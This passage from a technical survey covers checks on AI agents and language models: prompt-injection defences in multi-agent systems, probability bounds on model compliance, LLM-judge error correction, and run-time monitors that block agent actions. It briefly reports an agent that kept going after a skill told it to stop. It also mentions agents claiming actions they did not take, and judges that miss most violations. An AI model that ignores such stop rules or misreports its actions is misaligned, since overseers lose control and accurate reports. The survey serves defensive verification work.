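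*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in multi-agent systems with five models, from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to Claude Fable 5. Giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, it lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The tests used no data policies, so they measure the benefit of separating the plan from the data but not that of labels. The few successful attacks show that protecting each agent doesn't fully protect the group, because one agent's untrusted data can become another's instructions.

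Comparisons like these may exaggerate how much protection reduces an agent's performance. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that real agents usually ask a person before doing anything risky, while the benchmarks let the unprotected agent act freely. Their version of FIDES, which knows the labels and policies while it plans, completed up to 9 per cent more AgentDojo tasks without human help than FIDES did, and cut the number of approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.9.

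### How far the labels can be trusted

CaMeL and FIDES track labels during a single run. CaMeLoT, which extends CaMeL, comes closer to abstract interpretation because it analyses the plan before any tool runs and covers every branch and any number of passes through a loop. It orders the sources of data as

trusted < user < untrusted < quarantined model,

and the join is whichever source is further to the right. In one example, the plan reads messages from a chat channel, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. The address gets the label "quarantined model". A rule requires recipients to be trusted, so CaMeLoT rejects the plan and tells the planning model which path broke the rule.

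Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of 28 CaMeL policies this way. They mostly leave the reader labels to CaMeL, because often nobody knows before the run who may read a value. For instance, the readers of a calendar entry depend on who was invited. For the same reason, the shop would check most of M2 during the conversation.

The analysis remains sound for data that the agent passes on directly, provided the original labels are correct and every tool handles them properly. For tools that have no labels, *APPA* (2026) records the results as "unknown" instead of assuming that they are trusted, which preserves soundness.

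The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove, *explicit secrecy*, does not cover what a recipient can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose the agent sends Anna a standard voucher only if her neighbour has returned a kettle. The voucher contains nothing private, but if Anna knows the rule, she can infer from its arrival that her neighbour returned a kettle. To prevent such leaks, the agent would have to stop almost all outgoing actions after reading private data, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

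Useful answers sometimes require lowering a label. If Anna asks how long repairs usually take, the agent might compute an average from hundreds of customers' orders, and the strict label of that average is {staff}. Before the agent can give Anna the average, somebody has to decide that it is harmless. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a checker makes these decisions by classifying each release of data as safe or blocked. The paper reports very low leakage but acknowledges that a mistake by the checker could leak private data, so the guarantee depends on the checker's judgement.

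### Grades of evidence

Labels that record a value's source or readers cannot settle M3. *Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) proposes a lattice for questions that depend on evidence from many places. The lattice is intended for program analysis, such as deciding whether a program is secure when it uses a library whose source code is unavailable. A language model searches the documentation and security warnings, and the analysis records the findings.

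Each claim has a pair of grades, one for supporting and one for refuting evidence. Each grade is absent, weak or strong. A pair is below another if neither of its grades is higher, and the join takes the higher grade in each position:

(weak, absent) ⊔ (absent, strong) = (weak, strong).

The result means that the model found weak evidence for the claim and strong evidence against it, not that the claim is both true and false.

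Whenever a claim's pair of grades rises, the analysis re-examines the claims linked to it. Each grade can rise at most twice, so each pair can rise at most four times, and an analysis of ten fixed claims must stop after at most 40 rises. If the model can add claims during the analysis, the number of claims needs a limit too.

The shop could apply this to the voucher reply, which contrasts claims that can take several weeks with a voucher that arrives today. Suppose the customer has a broken kettle and the shop asks about three claims:

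- C1: the reply gives her a fair idea of how long a claim takes.
- C2: the reply makes clear that she can choose between a claim and the voucher.
- C3: the reply does not mislead her.

An analysis might go as follows:

| Step | What the model finds | Claim | Pair before | New evidence | Pair after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims for all products take three weeks on average. | C1 | (absent, absent) | (weak, absent) | (weak, absent) |
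| 2 | The reply mentions both options. | C2 | (absent, absent) | (weak, absent) | (weak, absent) |
| 3 | The reply sets a slow claim against a fast voucher. | C3 | (absent, absent) | (absent, weak) | (absent, weak) |
| 4 | Claims for kettles take four days on average. | C1 | (weak, absent) | (absent, strong) | (weak, strong) |
| 5 | The reply suggests a delay that is unlikely for her kettle. | C3 | (absent, weak) | (absent, strong) | (absent, strong) |

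The doubt in step 3 sends the model back to C1 with a narrower question, which leads to the figure for kettles. Mitchell and Wang's own example develops in a similar way. The model first finds nothing wrong with a library that reads incoming data. It then notices that no other part of the program checks the data properly, searches for that specific danger, and finds a security warning. (They made up the library and the warning.)

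The pairs also distinguish reasons for being undecided. If C3 ends at (absent, absent), the model has found nothing and the shop can keep looking. If it ends at (strong, strong), the evidence conflicts, and asking a person makes more sense.

An early mistake is hard to undo, because a join never lowers a grade. Suppose the four-day average was really for toasters. The strong refutation of C1 remains, and even excellent evidence for C1 can only turn the pair into (strong, strong). Mitchell and Wang suggest either allowing a limited number of downward corrections, or running the analysis to the end, resetting the doubtful grades to "absent" and starting again, up to a fixed number of rounds. Both keep the analysis finite, but neither helps if the model makes the same mistake again.

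The grades also don't show how far to trust the evidence. Mitchell and Wang consider adding five levels of checking, from the model's opinion alone up to a check by a tool or a person. If strength and level were joined separately, strong evidence that rests on the model's opinion and weak evidence that a person has checked would combine into strong, checked evidence, which nobody has found. They avoid this by recording, for each level, the strongest evidence checked at least that well. The shop could then see whether "strong" comes from the order database or only from the model's impression.

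The method loses the soundness guarantee of abstract interpretation, and Mitchell and Wang don't claim otherwise. An interval stands for a set of values, but (weak, strong) summarises evidence rather than describing program states or replies, so there is no set of behaviours for it to over-estimate. The analysis stops once the grades stop changing, but they may still be wrong. They can also depend on the order in which the model processes the claims, because its answers depend on what it has already processed. The paper describes work in progress, without an implementation or an experiment, so there is no evidence yet that the method judges replies better than a single LLM judge.

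### Language models inside an abstract interpreter

In Agentic Interpretation, a language model acts as the transfer functions. In *Can LLMs Formally Reason as Abstract Interpreters for Program Analysis?*, Mitchell, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this for ordinary interval analysis, where a separate tool can check the result. They gave four models 22 C programs with loops and branches, along with worked examples of the method. The tool then checked whether the intervals at each point of a program covered every value the variables could have.

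With a prompt that followed the structure of the program, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave sound intervals at every point of 20 programs, and GPT-4o did so for 13. On a program with six nested loops, GPT-4o was right at 10 of 33 points, and Gemini never reached a final answer. DeepSeek-R1 got 8 of those points right with the same prompt, but 31 with a prompt to write equations for the whole program first and then solve them. Common errors were omitting widening and applying steps in the wrong order.

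These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But conventional analysers already do interval analysis reliably, using rules proven sound.

A more promising approach is to let the model advise an analyser that checks the advice. In the ten-slot ring example, a language model might guess the lost upper limit of 9 from a comment or a variable name, even if the program computes the ring's size. The analyser would then test whether [0, 9] is stable. If the model suggested 7 instead, the test would fail, and the wrong guess would only waste some time.

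*ABSINT-AI* (Wang, Pei and Solar-Lezama, 2025) combines a language model with an abstract interpreter to find bugs. Conventional analysers ignore the names of variables and fields, which often show what the data is for. The language model can use these names, and the paper reports up to 70 per cent fewer false positives with a guarantee that no bug is missed. A later version of *ABSINT-AI* analyses JavaScript, where objects in memory can differ greatly in structure. The model helps choose a suitable description for each object, whereas conventional analysers use one fixed scheme for all of them. According to Mitchell and Wang, *ABSINT-AI* keeps the guarantees of the underlying analyser.

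Guannan Wei, Zhuo Zhang and Caterina Urban presented a similar approach, LLMAAM, at ICFP/SPLASH (2025). They say that the analyser stays sound whatever the language model does, and that the model affects only precision. Their results were preliminary.

The shop could use this kind of tool to reduce false alarms about its payment code. It would not help with M3, because there is no sound analyser of misleading replies for a language model to guide.

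## Bounding the probability that a language model complies

A proof about the payment tool can cover every request because the code can produce only certain payouts. Unless the shop constrains decoding, the refund agent's language model could write any text, so for almost any specification, some possible answer violates it. A verifier can instead bound P, the total probability of the answers that an oracle accepts.

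Computing P exactly is infeasible because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁶⁰ possible answers of 32 tokens. But most of these answers have almost no probability, and a verifier can skip them if it keeps track of their total probability.

### How BEAVER searches the answers

Wadhwa and colleagues at the University of Illinois first posted BEAVER, a verifier that works this way, in December 2025. It stores partial answers in a tree. The root is the empty answer, and each branch adds one token and multiplies the answer's probability by that token's. A special end token finishes an answer. The leaves make up the *frontier*, and each one is a finished answer that complies, a finished answer that violates, or an unresolved answer.

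At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved leaf. If it is a finished answer, the oracle classifies it. Otherwise, BEAVER runs the model on it once (a *forward pass*) and adds all possible next tokens as new leaves. The lower bound on P is the total probability of the answers that comply. The upper bound is that total plus the probability of all unresolved leaves.

Suppose a customer's broken kettle is under the legal guarantee, and she asks, "Is the repair free?" The oracle rejects any reply that denies her the free repair. To keep the tree small, every word here is one token and the replies are very short.

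| Step | Most probable unresolved leaf | Probability | Result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty answer | 1.00 | "Yes" 0.65, "No" 0.20, "Please" 0.10, all others 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | "Yes …" | 0.65 | ends 0.38, "free" 0.22, "but" 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | "Yes", finished | 0.38 | complies | 0.38 | 1 |
| 4 | "Yes, free …" | 0.22 | ends 0.22 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 5 | "Yes, free", finished | 0.22 | complies | 0.60 | 1 |
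| 6 | "No …" | 0.20 | ends 0.15, "charge" 0.05 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 7 | "No", finished | 0.15 | violates | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The answers that comply have a total probability of 0.60, those that violate the mandate have 0.15, and the unresolved ones have 0.25. The probability of compliance, P, is therefore between 0.60, if all the unresolved answers violate the mandate, and 0.85, if they all comply. Even 0.85 is below the 0.90 that the shop requires, so the prompt is certainly risky, whatever comes after "Please".

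The bounds are sound after every step because the probabilities of a partial answer's possible continuations, including stopping there, add up to the probability of the partial answer itself. Step 2 splits 0.65 into 0.38, 0.22 and 0.05, which changes neither bound. Only the oracle's verdicts change the bounds. An answer's probability is added to the lower bound if it complies and subtracted from the upper bound if it violates. The user can stop at any time and still have valid bounds.

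An unresolved leaf works much like a description in an abstract domain because it stands for all its continuations at once. The verifier records only that together they add between 0 and the leaf's probability to P. But BEAVER runs the model on actual text rather than on regions of numbers, so it avoids the layer-by-layer bounds that get looser in deep networks. A larger model increases the compute needed for each forward pass without loosening the bounds.

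In practice BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable tokens at each step. It adds the probability of everything it discards to the upper bound, as if all of it complied, so the bound stays sound. An earlier tool, LLMChecker, also follows only the most likely tokens, for example until they cover 90 per cent of the probability at each step. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) computes exact results for this retained part and collects the rest in separate end states. After ten tokens the retained part may be only 35 per cent of the total (0.9¹⁰), so finding no biased text in it does not rule out biased text in the other 65 per cent.

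BEAVER stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a tolerance ε, or when it has used up its budget of forward passes. A partial answer is at least as probable as anything that extends it, so any verifier of this kind has to run the model on every partial answer more probable than ε. BEAVER runs it on exactly those, so no such verifier can reach the tolerance in fewer passes. Another search might still show sooner that a prompt is risky, if it happens to find the violating answers first. In tests, two other selection rules needed 1.3 to 2.4 times as many passes and changed the number of prompts found risky by at most two out of 300.

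### What the experiments found

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks:

- Privacy: the model sees five names with their email addresses and has to supply a sixth address. The oracle rejects answers that contain a real address from a published collection of emails from the company Enron. Answers have at most 16 tokens.
- Secure code: the model continues a C or C++ program, and the oracle searches for known insecure patterns. Answers have at most 32 tokens.
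- Toxicity: the model finishes a provocative sentence. The oracle is a small classifier, Detoxify, and it rejects an answer if any beginning of it scores 0.5 or more. The limit is again 32 tokens.

Each task had 300 prompts, and the threshold was 0.90. The table gives the number of risky, safe and undecided prompts.

| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
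| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Every prompt came with a system prompt that urged the model to misbehave, so these numbers don't describe ordinary use. Nearly half of the secure-code prompts stayed undecided.

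The baseline draws whole answers at random and adds the exact probability of each new answer to the complying or violating total. Its bounds are also sound. On toxicity, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the baseline with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On secure code, it found 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the two methods found almost the same number, but the baseline needed 13 times as many passes.

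Much of BEAVER's advantage on toxicity probably comes from rejecting partial answers. If no continuation can repair a violation, BEAVER can count every answer that begins that way as violating, whereas the sampling method counts only the one answer it drew. BEAVER checked partial answers after every token on toxicity, mostly at line ends on secure code, and not at all on privacy. The privacy answers are also shorter, which helps sampling. Rejecting partial answers would work for part of M2, because the agent cannot take back an address once it has sent it, but it doesn't work for M3, because a later sentence can correct a misleading one.

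BEAVER needed an average of 19 forward passes per prompt on privacy, 538 on toxicity and 1,138 on secure code. Toxicity and secure code each took about two minutes per prompt. On toxicity, the classifier took up 73 per cent of that time, so using a large LLM judge as the oracle could require far more compute than running the model under test. Greater precision also requires more passes. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of undecided prompts from 176 to 99 but raised the average number of passes from about 220 to 6,100.

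The verdicts also depend on how the deployed system picks tokens. The main experiments used the model's raw probabilities. If Qwen3-4B instead always picks the most probable token, each prompt has only one answer. The result on secure code then changes from 103 risky, 53 safe and 144 undecided to 85 risky and 215 safe. The shop should therefore verify the model under the setting it uses.

### Long answers

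The refund agent's replies are much longer than 32 tokens, which limits BEAVER more than the model's size does. If each token of the most likely reply has a probability of 0.9, a 16-token reply has a probability of 0.19, a 32-token reply 0.03, and a 150-token reply about one in seven million. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would never reach the end of a single 150-token reply. The lower bound would stay at 0, so BEAVER could not show that any prompt is safe.

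The method works better for short outputs. When the agent classifies a complaint as "faulty", "late" or "change of mind", the answer is a few tokens long, so BEAVER can compute the probability of the right label for a given message almost exactly.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer have the same problem, because the reasoning is long. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 pieces of reasoning per prompt and bounded only the short answer after each. On secure code, the reasoning sometimes contained a draft that passed the oracle, but the final answer was still risky after 22 per cent of such drafts for one model and 49 per cent for another. In the cases the team inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line, so the final answer did not necessarily contradict it.

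### From one prompt to many

A bound for one customer's message doesn't cover the next, so Wadhwa and colleagues also study many prompts together. They draw 300 at random from a defined collection, count the risky ones and compute a *Clopper–Pearson interval*. This standard method, from 1934, turns a count from independent draws into a range that contains the true share with a chosen confidence. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 42 per cent of the privacy prompts in the collection are risky for each of the five models. For toxicity prompts, the lower bound is between 83 and 90 per cent for three models, but 14 and 26 per cent for the two Qwen3 models. The count treats undecided prompts as not risky, so the true share could be above the upper ends of these intervals.

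The shop could do the same with safe prompts. If it drew 300 customer messages and BEAVER showed that P is at least 0.99 for each, then with 95 per cent confidence this would hold for at least 98.8 per cent of such messages, so at least 97.8 per cent of replies would satisfy the oracle (0.988 × 0.99). This assumes that future customers write the same kinds of messages, which may not be true after a product recall, for example.

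### Statistical bounds from sampled answers

The same kind of interval works for the answers to a single prompt. If the oracle accepts all of 1,000 independently sampled answers, P is at least 0.996 with 95 per cent confidence. This method works for answers of any length and, unlike BEAVER, needs no token probabilities, so the shop can use it with a model available only through a provider's interface.

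In clear-cut cases, sampling can take fewer forward passes than BEAVER. If ten sampled answers all violate, P is at most 0.31 with 95 per cent confidence, and ten answers of 32 tokens take at most 320 forward passes. BEAVER averaged 595 for Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, where most of the probability was on violating answers. The factor of 7.6 is an advantage over a sampling method whose bounds hold with certainty, not over ordinary confidence intervals.

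BEAVER's bounds are certain, unlike statistical confidence intervals. Among 1,500 separate intervals with 95 per cent confidence, about 75 may be wrong, and nobody can tell which. Choosing between versions of a system causes a similar problem, because one of them may pass by luck. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which bounds the risk of systems that filter a model's output, limits the total chance of wrongly approving any of the configurations it tests. Small samples also produce wide intervals. *Lumos* (2025) combined each request with 50 random jailbreaks (texts meant to get round a model's safety training), and one request's interval for the probability of a safe answer ran from 0.60 to 1.

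Rare violations are the hardest case for sampling. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 3B a harmful request and used a list of banned terms as the oracle. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, sampling found no violation and bounded the probability of one only between 0 and 0.052. Their method, which searches the tree of answers and uses a concept direction to decide where violations are likely, found violating answers with a total probability of about 4 in 10 million. This total is a sound lower bound even if the concept direction is wrong, because a wrong direction only makes the search less productive. The method can show that harm is possible and provide an example, but it can't show that a prompt is safe.

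### What the bound says about M3

For M3 the oracle would have to be an LLM judge. Wadhwa and colleagues allow this if the judge is deterministic, but even a model that always picks the most probable token can give different answers to the same input, because other requests processed at the same time affect the rounding. *MarginGate* (2026) finds that such changes are rare and happen when two tokens are almost equally probable, so it recomputes only those steps. Rounding may also affect the probabilities of the model under test. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a run with the same settings, 3 to 6 of 300 verdicts changed.

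A deterministic judge can still be wrong. BEAVER then bounds J, the probability that the judge approves the answer, while the shop wants to know θ, the probability that the answer really complies. If the judge approves a share a of the complying answers and a share b of the violating ones, then

J = aθ + b(1 − θ), and therefore θ = (J − b)/(a − b).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this relation in a slightly different notation. The second form is a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests. Applied to the bounds of 0.60 and 0.85 from the kettle example, it gives:

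| Complying answers approved (a) | Violating answers approved (b) | Bounds on θ | Verdict at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.60–0.85 | risky |
| 95% | 20% | 0.53–0.87 | risky |
| 90% | 20% | 0.57–0.93 | undecided |
| 70% | 50% | 0.50–1.00 | undecided |

If the judge rejects one complying answer in ten, the verdict no longer holds. In the last row, the judge approves good and bad answers at such similar rates that its approval is weak evidence of compliance. The correction divides by a − b, so it also magnifies any error in measuring a and b. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small.

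Verdicts of "safe" can fail in the same way. Suppose BEAVER shows that the judge approves a reply with probability between 0.97 and 0.98. If the judge never rejects a complying reply but catches only one violation in five, θ is between 0.85 and 0.90, so 10 to 15 per cent of the replies mislead customers. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found roughly this detection rate for a judge of deployed transaction agents, but it counted patterns of violation rather than single replies, so the figure is only a rough guide. The paper also points out that a rejection rate near zero is almost no evidence of the true violation rate unless people check some of the replies themselves.

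When violations are rare, wrongly rejected replies matter more. If 1 per cent of replies mislead and the judge catches all of them but also rejects 2 per cent of the good ones, it rejects about 3 per cent in total, which is about three times the true violation rate.

The correction has a more basic weakness when the bound is for a single prompt. The shop can measure a and b only as averages over many replies, but the judge's errors may be concentrated on certain prompts. It might approve the voucher reply every time. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the related point that, in content moderation, error rates from a convenient test set can mislead if the judge does worse on the items that people see most. So sound bounds on J give sound bounds on θ only if a and b are correct for that prompt.

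### Testing with human labels

Statistical methods can allow for uncertainty about a and b, at least when these are treated as averages. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) measure the judge on a small human-labelled sample and estimate the failure rate from a large sample labelled only by the judge. Suppose the shop wants to show that fewer than 10 per cent of replies mislead, and the judge rejects 80 per cent of misleading replies and 5 per cent of good ones. The judge would then reject 12.5 per cent of the replies from an agent exactly at the limit (0.05 + 0.75 × 0.10).

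The agent has to stay well below that, because the judge's error rates are only estimates. Suppose people have labelled 200 replies and found 12 misleading ones, and the judge has labelled 10,000 more. To keep the risk of wrongly approving the agent at 5 per cent, the test can pass it only if the judge rejects at most 9.4 per cent of replies. If 6 per cent of replies mislead, the judge rejects about 9.5 per cent, so the agent narrowly fails. The 200 human labels alone would have passed it. With this judge, the 10,000 extra verdicts make the test slightly worse. Feng and colleagues prove a condition for when a judge helps. A judge that rejected 95 per cent of misleading replies and 1 per cent of good ones would meet it here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also proposes a way to choose which replies people label so that the confidence interval is shorter.

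All of this assumes that every reply has a correct label, so Feng and colleagues list subjective tasks as an open problem. Because readers disagree about cases like the voucher reply, a and b have no definite values for M3.

For very short answers, the shop could replace the judge with several human readers. In the kettle example, they would read three finished answers, which account for 0.75 of the probability. The shop would count an answer as complying or violating only if the readers agreed, and would leave disputed answers unresolved. If readers disagreed about "Yes, free", perhaps because the customer has to pay the postage, the lower bound would drop from 0.60 to 0.38 and the upper bound would stay at 0.85.

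## Checking the actions of AI agents

The refund agent can correct a misleading sentence in its next message, but if it pays out 300 euros without approval, the shop may never get the money back. The shop therefore wants a verdict before the agent acts. The order of actions also matters, because an approval under M1 only counts if it comes before the payment. A verifier can use only the information in the log.

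### M1 as a run-time check

Li and colleagues built VIGIL to enforce the written rules that come with agent *skills*, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that extend what an agent can do. VIGIL checks the trace so far together with the action the agent wants to take next. Suppose the trace looks like this, and the payment in e3 is still waiting for permission:

| Event | Action | Arguments |
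|---|---|---|
| e1 | approve | refund = 17 |
| e2 | pay | refund = 17, amount = 250 |
| e3 (pending) | pay | refund = 18, amount = 300 |

In the raw log, a payment might appear as a tool call, a shell command or one field of a larger request. VIGIL converts each of these into an event with an action, named arguments, a status (success or error) and a shortened copy of the output. It then lists facts about these events, such as "the amount in e3 is 300" and "e1 comes before e3". The actions, argument names and values that occur in the run become the vocabulary for the rules.

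A language model, Claude Opus 4.6 in the experiments, drafts each rule in this vocabulary. Ordinary code rejects drafts that use any other terms, and the model never judges the trace itself. The rule language has ready-made forms for common patterns such as "never", "only after" and "must be followed by". M1 needs "only after", written prec:

prec( action ∈ {pay} ∧ amount ∈ {250, 300} ∧ refund = x, action ∈ {approve} ∧ refund = x )

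An event that matches the first part may happen only if an earlier event matches the second part with the same x. The published language has no "greater than", so "above 200" is written as the set of amounts above 200 that occur in this run. The language can't add either, so a rule could catch two payments of 150 euros on one order only if the payment tool recorded the running total as an argument.

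VIGIL turns the rule into one condition per event. The condition for e2 is true because e1 approved refund 17. The condition for e3 is false because no earlier event approved refund 18. The Z3 solver therefore finds that the conditions contradict the facts, and it returns a smallest set of conditions that still contradicts them. Here that set contains only the condition for e3, so VIGIL can identify e3 as the offending event and block the payment. The shop can then ask a manager or let the agent make a new plan.

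Blocking doesn't work for duties. If the agent must report a data leak but doesn't, there is no action to block. VIGIL checks at the end of the run whether the agent met such duties.

The check also assumes that anything missing from the facts did not happen. This leads to a false alarm if the log lacks an approval that a manager gave by phone, and to a wrong "complies" if it lacks a payment that a script made. An abstract interpreter would treat a script it can't analyse as one that might have paid anybody any amount. This would be sound, but M1 would be undecided after every such script until somebody looked at the script.

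### How well VIGIL works

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. They compared it with an LLM judge that read the whole trace and with two systems, AgentSpec and Progent, that decide on one proposed action at a time.

| System | Violating runs found (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| LLM judge (Claude Opus 4.6) | 48 | 5 |
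| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The choice of runs favours VIGIL. The team kept a violating run only if the trace showed both the broken rule and the events responsible, and discarded runs with ambiguous rules. So the test contains many rules like M1 and none like M3. The team itself also translated the rules for AgentSpec and Progent, as closely as those systems' languages allowed. On AgentDojo, where a single call is usually enough to show the violation, VIGIL found 298 of 300 violations and the judge found 297, with nearly the same number of false alarms.

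VIGIL's remaining errors arose outside the solver. In one missed violation, a script created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. Both steps happened inside the script, so neither became an event. In one false alarm, the language model had turned a rule about bulk calendar changes into a rule about all calendar changes, so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

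VIGIL found 96 per cent of the violations when the arguments of each call were recorded, but only 64 per cent without them, because it could no longer identify which file or value a call concerned. Under M1, it would detect a payment and an approval but could not determine whether they belonged to the same refund.

The team also ran 216 tasks with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, replacing the external tools with stand-ins that only logged the calls. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, of which the team confirmed 34. For example, a Databricks skill tells agents to stop if the company's command-line tool is missing or out of date. The agent checked the version, didn't get the required result, and carried on. These numbers don't measure how many violations VIGIL missed.

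On the 152 runs, VIGIL averaged 4.4 seconds per trace. The language model accounted for over 90 per cent of that time, and a shop could avoid most of it by storing the finished rules.

### Checking the workflow in advance

Some companies fix the steps of an agent's work in advance as a graph and let the language model choose only which branch to take. A model checker can then explore every path through the graph and look for violations before the agent serves any customers.

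Suppose the shop's workflow checks the refund amount, waits for a manager's approval if it is above 200 euros, and then pays. If a payment fails, the agent may correct the details and try again. A model checker would find a path on which the agent checks a refund of 150 euros, the payment fails, the agent changes the amount to 250, and the retry goes through without another check. Testers might easily miss this path, since it requires a failed payment and an unusual correction.

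*AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes the general approach, which is to assume that the language model may make any available choice. A property that holds for every choice then holds whatever the model does, just as a proof about the payment tool can allow for every label the agent might assign. The proof needs a graph of the agent's possible steps, but many agents decide on their next step as they run. Even with a graph, the proof doesn't show that the running software follows it.

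The paper offers 23 templates for temporal-logic rules, including one that requires human approval for high-risk tool calls and one that forbids deceptive responses to a person's question. The second resembles a formal version of M3, but its formula contains "the response is deceptive" as a single true-or-false fact, which the model checker cannot evaluate. Some other component would have to do the hard part of M3, which is deciding whether a response is deceptive.

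The experiments in *AgentVerify* measure how well the system found violations in finished traces from 15 made-up scenarios. They don't test whether it can check actions before an agent takes them. The system was right in 86.67 per cent of cases, against 80 per cent for a simpler method, a difference of about one scenario.

Dantas and colleagues report more useful results for a different tool, AgentProof. It extracts the graph from the code of four common agent frameworks and checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of 18 workflows, 27 per cent had structural defects and 55 per cent failed a rule about human approval. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the check can find real problems quickly where a graph exists.

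### Checking each action

AgentSpec works with agents that have no fixed graph. Each rule has a trigger (such as a call to the payment tool), a condition, and a response (such as blocking the call). Dantas and colleagues report that it prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions in tests with simulated household robots, and that each rule took milliseconds to evaluate. AgentSpec did much worse on Li and colleagues' runs because the evidence for a violation was often several steps earlier.

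The simplest checks only reject an action, and the agent has to work out what to do instead. Agent-C restricts the model while it writes a tool call, so that it can only produce one that complies with the temporal rules. Dantas and colleagues report that this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent. The share of tasks it completed also rose, from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent, because the restriction leads the model to a permitted action instead of just stopping it.

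*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) takes this idea further for a car's voice assistant. A language model translates the carmaker's policy into rules once. Before each action, ordinary code works out what else the policy requires and gives the agent a list of the missing calls.

One rule is that when the air conditioning goes on, the assistant must close all windows that are more than 20 per cent open. Suppose the four windows are 25, 100, 0 and 10 per cent open and the agent proposes only to switch on the air conditioning. The code returns two calls, to close the driver's window and the front passenger's. It also simulates the agent's proposal, so if the agent proposed to switch on the air conditioning and open every window halfway, the code would require it to close all four. When the code can't predict the effect of an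 action, it marks the affected values as unknown, much as an abstract interpreter would.

Another 25 checks cover general mistakes. For instance, the agent may use only identifiers that appeared in an earlier tool result, and it may not claim to have closed the windows unless it made the matching tool call.

The team entered this system in a competition with 30 hidden tasks, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent. Each task ran three times.

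| | With the checks | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in all three runs | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Tokens per run | 362,000 | 82,000 |
| Time per turn | 19.2 s | 3.2 s |

The difference in the first row is a single task. The checks worked best on tasks that tempted the agent to make things up. The agent succeeded in all three runs on 70 per cent of those tasks, but on only 40 per cent of ambiguous requests. Bouchekir and colleagues explain that code can check whether the agent asked the driver a question and got a "yes", but not whether it should have asked.

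They also say the checks guarantee compliance, which is too strong. The system lets the agent revise a rejected draft only a limited number of times. It then releases the last version without checking it, even if the previous version still broke a rule. That may suit an assistant that has to answer a driver, but for M1 the shop should leave the payment blocked.

### Proving things about the access policy

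The shop can also put the limit into the payment system, as an access policy that permits or denies each request. The agent then can't bypass the limit by reasoning badly, provided every payment goes through that system. But the policy might contain a mistake, especially if an AI agent wrote it.

In August 2026, Google released a verifier for policies in its Common Expression Language (CEL). Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives an example that is close to M1. A policy is supposed to admit software to the live system only if the requester is an administrator or has approval, but its first rule admits privileged software without checking either condition. The verifier tries to prove that the policy rejects every request from someone who is not an administrator and has no approval. It fails, and returns a request that the policy would wrongly admit.

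For M1, the shop would assume an amount above 200 and no approval, and ask the verifier to prove that the policy refuses the payment. A successful proof covers every possible request. The verifier returns "Inconclusive" if the result depends on a function it can't interpret. Google claims that every reported violation is therefore real, but gives no measurements.

Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, also allows this kind of analysis. Li and colleagues point out that such languages evaluate each request separately, whereas rules for agents often depend on what happened earlier in the run. A policy that checks only the current amount can allow two payments of 150 euros that together exceed the limit. The shop can fix this by passing in the running total, but then the proof holds only if that total is correct.

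The four types of check compare as follows:

| What the shop checks | What "complies" establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The workflow, in advance | No path through the graph breaks the rule. | Whether the software follows the graph |
| Each action | This action passed the rules that apply to it. | Violations spread over several steps, and what the agent does next |
| The trace so far | The recorded events satisfy the rule. | Anything the log lacks |
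| The access policy | The policy refuses every forbidden request. | Whether its inputs are true and every action goes through it |

All of these also depend on how the mandate is translated into the rule. For M1, they complement each other. A proof about the policy can show that the payment system refuses any large payment without an approval on file, and a trace check can confirm that the approval came from a manager and belongs to this refund.

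### What happens when a verifier blocks an agent

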